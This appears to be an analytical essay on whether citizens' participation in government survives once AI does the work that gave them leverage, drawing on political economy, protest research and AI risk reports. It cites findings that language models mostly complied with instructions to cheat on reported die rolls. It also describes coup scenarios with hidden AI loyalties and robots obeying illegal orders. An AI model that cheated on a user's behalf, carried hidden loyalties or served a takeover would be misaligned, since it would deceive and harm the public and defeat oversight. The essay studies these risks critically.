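In July 2018 the French government lowered the speed limit on most two-lane country roads from 90 to 80 kilometres an hour. That winter, some protesters in the yellow vest movement, which began as a protest against fuel taxes, burned speed cameras or covered them with paint or tape. In January 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that vandals had hit about 60% of the country's fixed cameras. The state replaced them, in some places with new models on tall masts, but at the end of the year parliament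 let local authorities bring back the limit of 90, and many did.

The protesters objected to the speed limit, to taxes and to cameras they saw as a way to raise money, and there is little sign that they would have liked police officers with radar guns any better. Still, the case shows that automatic punishment depends on roadside equipment, which people can damage. A valve on a farm is just as easy to damage, and the farmer may be the only witness.

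Somebody also has to design the valves, replace their batteries, collect the fines and vote the money every year. In the model, these people's conduct is mostly uncovered. A technician whose brother farms nearby can take three weeks to repair a broken meter, and the council would struggle to prove that one week was enough. Szelenyi's reading of Weber, in which a ruler mainly needs the belief of the staff, fits this situation well. Software reduces the number of people whose goodwill the council needs, but the council will still need some people's goodwill until machines do the upkeep.

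### How far AI shrinks the uncovered area

AI and better sensors extend what a state can enforce. OpenET, a service covering the western United States, uses satellite images to estimate how much water each field loses through its soil and leaves. A 2024 study compared its estimates with measurements from instruments on the ground and found an average monthly error of about 17% on cropland. A farmer who takes 50% more than his ration would probably stand out in these estimates, even without a meter on his well. A farmer who takes 10% more would not, and the council would risk accusing innocent people if it tried to catch him.

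Effort is harder for software to enforce. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling ran an online experiment with 244 pairs of people, one acting as manager and the other as worker. Workers moved sliders on a screen to an exact point and earned money for each one they placed. In some rounds they earned nothing unless they reached a minimum number. Either the manager or an algorithm decided whether to impose the minimum. Workers did more under a minimum that the manager had chosen, but afterwards they were less likely to trust that manager with any money. A minimum chosen by the algorithm had neither effect. The researchers also report that three reviews of automated monitoring at work found more stress but no consistent gain in performance.

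AI monitoring may have little effect on people who already care about the work. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026), 1,491 American volunteers wrote fundraising messages for a charity for people who cannot afford enough food. Those who were only weakly committed to the cause put in 11 to 14% less effort when an AI rather than a person would evaluate their messages. Strongly committed volunteers worked as hard either way. An AI monitor would then reduce effort most among people whose motive to do more than the minimum is already weak.

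AI could also do the work itself. A council that no longer relied on human inspectors or clerks would not have to worry about how hard they tried, and robots could find leaks that people might not take the time to report. The council would still depend on residents to describe their own needs honestly, and on what they tell their own AI agents to do.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes covering that last part by designing AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for order them to. A farmer's irrigation agent would then keep to the ration at night because it was trained to, without inspectors or fines. In the model, its builders would have set *m* very high. This would be close to Lessig's idea, except that the law would be built into the farmer's own assistant instead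 of his well.

The models tested in experiments published the same year were far from this. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the number they reported after rolling a die. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. When they could hand the task to a machine and tell it only how far to favour profit over accuracy, fewer than one in five kept it honest. Human helpers mostly refused plain instructions to cheat, while language models mostly complied. Warnings written for the specific task reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. Newer models may refuse more often, but farmers who would never falsify a water report themselves might let an agent do it, so AI could make reporting less honest before improving it.

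Even an AI agent that never breaks the law can act only on the information it has. A farmer can falsely tell it that the second well is dry, or use an older model that follows instructions without checking them. To prevent this, the council would have to control which software people run and check what they tell it, which is much more intrusive than a meter on a pump. The German surveys suggest that people resist this kind of control most, because it intrudes on their homes. How much their resistance would matter depends on whether people still build and run the system or AI has taken over that work too.

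## Does acceptance matter once people can no longer resist?

Residents who hate the water ration can refuse to pay their bills, go on strike, resign from the council's staff or break the valves. The council has to take these threats seriously because it needs the residents' money, work and obedience. If AI ran the wells, brought in the revenue and guarded the pumps, the council could ignore their anger, and much of the argument for involving them in decisions to win their acceptance would disappear.

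### What rulers need from the people they rule

A ruler can take money by force, but collectors are expensive and people hide what they have. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that states therefore depend on "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which most people pay without being forced but the state punishes the cheats it catches. People keep paying as long as they think the government is keeping its promises and others are paying too. A ruler who loses their confidence has to hire more collectors. This gives rulers a selfish reason to bargain with taxpayers and to tolerate parliaments where they can do so.

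States have also needed soldiers, workers and officials. In 1918, after nearly four years of war, Britain gave the vote to almost all men from the age of 21, and from 19 if they had served in the war. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues trace public schooling and wider political rights partly to the state's need for educated workers and motivated soldiers. They note that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police.

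In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe feared revolution, so they gave the vote to poor people who were likely to use it to tax them. A promise of money would not have been believable, because an elite can offer money while crowds fill the streets but has no reason to keep paying after they go home. Voting rights are harder to take back, so they make the offer credible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave this commitment problem a prominent place in its account of the work for which Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson won that year's Nobel prize in economics.

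In an invented example that fits their model, four fifths of the people are poor and earn 10 a year each, and the rest earn 60 each. A revolution would destroy half the economy and let the poor share what was left.

1. If nothing changes, a poor person has 10 a year.
2. After a revolution, a poor person has 12.5.
3. In a democracy, the poor majority taxes all income at 50%, the highest rate that people will not evade, and shares the money equally. A poor person then has 15.
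4. The elite can instead keep power and pay out the same amount only in years when a revolution could succeed. If one year in five is like that, the promise is worth about 11.4 a year to a poor person who values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. A revolution is worth more, so the elite has to concede the vote.
5. If three years in five are like that, the promise is worth 13.2. The poor accept it, and the elite keeps power.

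People who can nearly always revolt are less likely to get the vote than people who rarely can, because a constant threat makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the best-developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state.

British history fits the theory fairly well. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, after reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave more people the vote. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany were followed by democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other causes contributed, especially to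 votes for women. Elites' values changed, rival factions wanted new supporters, and the middle class pushed for reform.

Rights also have to survive after the danger has passed. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Barry Weingast argues that a constitution is stable only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits. Officials will respect those limits if they expect citizens to act together against anyone who breaks them, but citizens find this hard to coordinate. Suppose the council takes water from the farmers and gives some of it to householders. The farmers are too few to resist alone, and the householders gain by keeping quiet. A written rule helps because everyone knows in advance what counts as a breach, so householders can defend the farmers this year and expect the farmers to defend them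 later.

### When mass protest wins

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Erica Chenoweth (2020) counted 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to bring down a government or win territorial independence. Of the 565 that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth attributes the difference to nonviolent campaigns attracting more people from more parts of society, including people the government relies on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners turned against apartheid after strikes and boycotts.

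Resistance is more likely to succeed when soldiers and police refuse to suppress it. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns and found that when a government had responded with violence, large-scale defections by security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chance of success. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, count soldiers as defecting if they do nothing, even if they don't join the protesters. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's government, and the armed forces waiting nearby let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

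These figures may exaggerate what people can achieve by resisting. Soldiers sometimes desert because a government is already falling, so desertions may be partly a result of the campaign's success. Stephan and Chenoweth also acknowledge that their data leave out campaigns that governments crushed at the start.

Protest was becoming less effective before AI could have had much to do with it. Between 2010 and 2019, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements. Their average peak size has fallen to 1.3% of the population, from 2.7% in the 1990s. They also rely on marches instead of strikes, and organise online, where governments can watch them. Race Maksimovic and Raqib (2026), in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, agree that movements have mistaken visibility for leverage, but add that governments have modernised repression. Strikes can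 still work. In February 2020, striking hospital workers in Hong Kong got the government to close all but three of its border checkpoints.

However, soldiers who change sides are risky allies, and the army's leverage does not necessarily help the public. *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?* (Katz, 2026) describes Sean Paul Ashley's analysis of nonviolent revolutions from 1945 to 2013. Coups and civil wars were more likely after revolutions in which security forces had defected, and the new governments were less democratic.

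### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that gets its income from AI with today's rentier states, which get much of theirs from resources such as oil. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and can use its other income to keep the army and the elite loyal. Even so, the governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have long spent heavily on their citizens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) are therefore wrong to claim in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, that most citizens of those two countries, like most Venezuelans, live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king promised well over $100 billion for wages, housing and other benefits. In the terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, that looks like a payment to prevent a revolt without giving anyone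 a vote.

Some resource-rich states are democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969. Botswana, whose economy has depended largely on diamonds, has held elections since independence, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Other political scientists, such as Michael Ross, find that oil helps autocrats stay in power.

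But oil mainly frees a government from needing taxes. The government still needs people to pump the oil and defend the palace. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's exports, which helped bring down the Shah a few months later. An AI that could do the work of the oil workers and the soldiers would remove more of people's leverage than oil ever has, so the mixed record of rentier states is only weak reassurance.

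### How AI could end the dependence

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep the state working for them in two ways. They influence it openly, for example by voting, and they influence it without trying, because it cannot run without them. AI could weaken the second kind of influence through three changes:

- Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, so the state would have less reason to keep its people educated and productive.
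- AI could do the work of police and soldiers, who can now refuse orders and whose families a government cannot afford to harm too much. It could also detect unrest early enough to stop it.
- AI could draft and interpret laws that became too complicated for people to understand or challenge.

No one has to plan this loss of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. States would adopt AI because it is cheaper, because their rivals have it, and because AI officials do not take bribes or refuse orders for reasons of conscience. Crime might fall and services improve. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to work out which laws to pass and what the laws meant.

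In the example of the elite and the poor, a revolution that destroyed 60% of the economy instead of half would leave a poor person with 10 a year, the same as doing nothing. If AI-controlled weapons made revolution any more destructive than that, the poor would never revolt, and the elite would have no reason to offer them votes or money.

A small group could also use AI to take power suddenly. The research organisation Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could build in loyalties that nobody else detects. And a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan a takeover. Once in power, the group could use AI workers to defeat strikes, and eventually to replace even the allies who had helped it.

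Human soldiers currently make this harder. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of them hesitated, enough legislators got in to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it within about six hours. Machines might behave differently. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to buy military robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, some robots follow an illegal order.

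Companies that supply AI can refuse to cooperate, as soldiers can, but the United States has already punished one for trying. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the government for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation, two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A government that reasons this way will want AI that nobody outside it can restrain.

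The dispute also shows that the state still faces some constraints. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But a company's power to refuse is a poor substitute for participation, because citizens do not choose its executives or the conditions it sets.

### Could robots rule a hostile population?

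The main dispute in the online discussion of the essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* is whether a government with robot soldiers would still need popular support. The essay suggests that gunpowder helped democracy because it made armies depend on large numbers of ordinary people, and that cheap smart weapons may reverse this. One critic replies that occupiers fail because local people will not cooperate, not because they cannot win battles, and that robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people. The critic adds that insurgents could keep a government from using a region's mines and factories.

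Another participant answers that a ruler who wants only minerals does not need the population's cooperation. The critic concedes that robots could secure the mines if the ruler were willing to kill or drive out the inhabitants. A ruler's need for popular support would then protect people only from rulers unwilling to kill or expel them.

The link between weapons and democracy is also looser than the essay implies. One commenter points out that pikes, longbows and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before most of Europe became democratic. Another thinks democracy arises when armies depend on skilled citizens who can organise, such as the heavy infantry of ancient Athens. On that view, war would favour ordinary people if it were fought by many trained drone operators, but not if it were fought by a few companies' AI models.

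AI could also help the public resist. Weingast's householders and farmers fail to defend each other partly because they cannot easily agree on what counts as a breach. AI assistants could help them spot one and organise a response, provided they control the assistants. Forethought adds that even if AI reliably did what its operators wanted, a coup would still be possible, because the operators might be the ones planning it.

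### When the argument from acceptance stops working

If machines did all the town's work and enforced any rule completely, the AI's ration would produce its full value of 100, and the residents' own ration would produce 85, minus the value lost to their meetings. If acceptance matters only because angry people can cause trouble, the council would no longer have a reason to consult anyone.

This argument for participation weakens gradually. A council that still needs 20 engineers has to keep those 20 content, but not the other residents. It may also underestimate its opponents, since people who fear punishment hide their dissent. But each job that AI takes over gives the council less reason to care whether residents accept its decisions. The argument fails completely once residents have lost all influence, which is when supporters of participation would most want an argument for it.

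Some reasons for including people do not depend on their power to cause trouble, and others depend on the little that remains.

### The cost of feeling ruled

Residents who cannot resist the ration may still be unhappy about having no say in it. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2004), by the economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer, uses the term "procedural utility" for the wellbeing people get from how a decision is made, apart from its result. This wellbeing would be a reason to give people a say even if nobody could resist. It is still a reason about outcomes, because how people feel is one of the things a decision affects.

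The best-known evidence comes from Switzerland, where cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a public vote. Frey and Stutzer scored this ease from 1 to 6 for each canton and compared the scores with how satisfied about 6,000 residents said they were with their lives in the early 1990s. For each extra point, the share of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating was about 2.8 percentage points higher.

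People in the more democratic cantons might have been happier because they were getting better policies. To separate the two explanations, Frey and Stutzer looked at foreign residents, who lived under the same policies but could not vote in these ballots. Foreigners also seemed happier in cantons with more direct democracy, but the difference was smaller than for citizens, and Frey and Stutzer attribute the citizens' additional happiness to the right to take part. But foreigners may benefit less from a canton's policies for other reasons, such as having lived there for less time.

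In 2008 David Dorn, Justina Fischer, Gebhard Kirchgässner and Alfonso Sousa-Poza challenged the earlier result. They used newer survey data, took account of differences such as language and religion, and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction. German-speaking cantons tend to have stronger voting rights than French-speaking ones, so the earlier result may partly reflect cultural differences. The Swiss evidence is too uncertain to show that people who lose the vote will be much less happy.

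In the town, the residents' own ration would be the better choice if living under the AI's ration lowered their wellbeing by more than 15 units. Few studies give a comparable figure. The earlier experiment on decision rights implied a loss of about 14, just short of 15, but only for people who controlled the decision alone. The loss might also fade if residents come to rationalise a ration they cannot change, or if the AI persuades them to like it.

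### Sabotage by a few people

Even if mass protest stopped working, a few people might still be able to do serious damage. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that individual hackers or saboteurs could disrupt the large systems an automated state would depend on. In December 2022, somebody shot at two electrical substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some for days. AI could make it easier both to plan attacks like this and to prevent them.

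Preventing sabotage is also an outcome-based reason for participation, but a weak one. Suppose a vote raises acceptance of the ration from 60% to 80% in a town of 10,000. 2,000 people would still not accept it, and ten of them may be enough to wreck the pumps. A vote makes a mass uprising less likely because an uprising needs many people, but no vote will satisfy everyone who might plant a bomb. A council worried about saboteurs would probably do better to guard the pumps, or buy off the few people who can damage them, than to consult the whole town.

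### Rulers who care about consent

A ruler might ask for consent without needing it. One of the competing explanations for the spread of the vote is that elites' values changed. Developers could similarly train an AI to value people's agreement even when it could act without them. People would then keep their influence because the ruler wanted them to have it.

This describes how participation might survive, but it does not by itself give a reason to want it. A ruler who thinks it wrong to govern people without their agreement has a reason that doesn't depend on outcomes. Someone who cares only about outcomes could still prefer such a ruler, who is less likely to do terrible things to people. But this protection lasts only as long as the ruler's values do, and people with no leverage could do nothing if a successor, or a new version of the AI, cared less about consent.

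### Securing participation while people still have leverage

People who expect to lose their leverage can use it now to obtain rights that will protect them later. Acemoglu and Robinson make this argument about the vote, but with AI, people would not regain their leverage. The rights matter for the outcomes they protect, much like insurance. Suppose the AI's ration is worth 100 while its controllers govern well, but only 20 if they stop caring about the town. The residents' own ration, worth 85, is then the better choice if the chance of that happening is above about 19%. Unlike the argument from acceptance, which concerns how people will behave towards their rulers, this one concerns how rulers will behave towards people they do not need.

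But the rights may not last. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back, and explain that people are hard to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. Being hard to exclude is itself a kind of leverage. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, criticise scholars who equate law with a government able to enforce its rules. They argue that a legal order can also rest on ordinary people punishing breaches together. If people can no longer do that, a constitution protects them only if the rulers choose to obey it.

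Proposals therefore differ in how much they would protect people who had lost their leverage. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use, before they lose the incentive to serve their citizens. But a later government could repeal a tax law that pays people money, so it resembles the elite's promise to the poor. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, propose giving people power over the systems themselves. Representative bodies would have to authorise public uses of AI, local institutions such as tenant councils could refuse them, and individuals would have a constitutional right to resist. These protections are stronger as long as refusal still has some effect, but a tenant council could do little to stop a government that can install the system anyway.

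To make such a government less likely, Forethought recommends that military AI come from several suppliers, that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, and that AI systems refuse to help with one. The last rule would give AI systems something like a soldier's ability to disobey, if their builders could make it reliable and later rulers could not remove it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

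The examples of Norway and Botswana suggest that rights established before a windfall can survive it, but their governments never stopped needing citizens as workers and officials. A written promise of consultation would therefore protect the town's residents less than a rule that kept some of the pumps under the control of people they elect. The residents should demand this rule while the council still needs their engineers.
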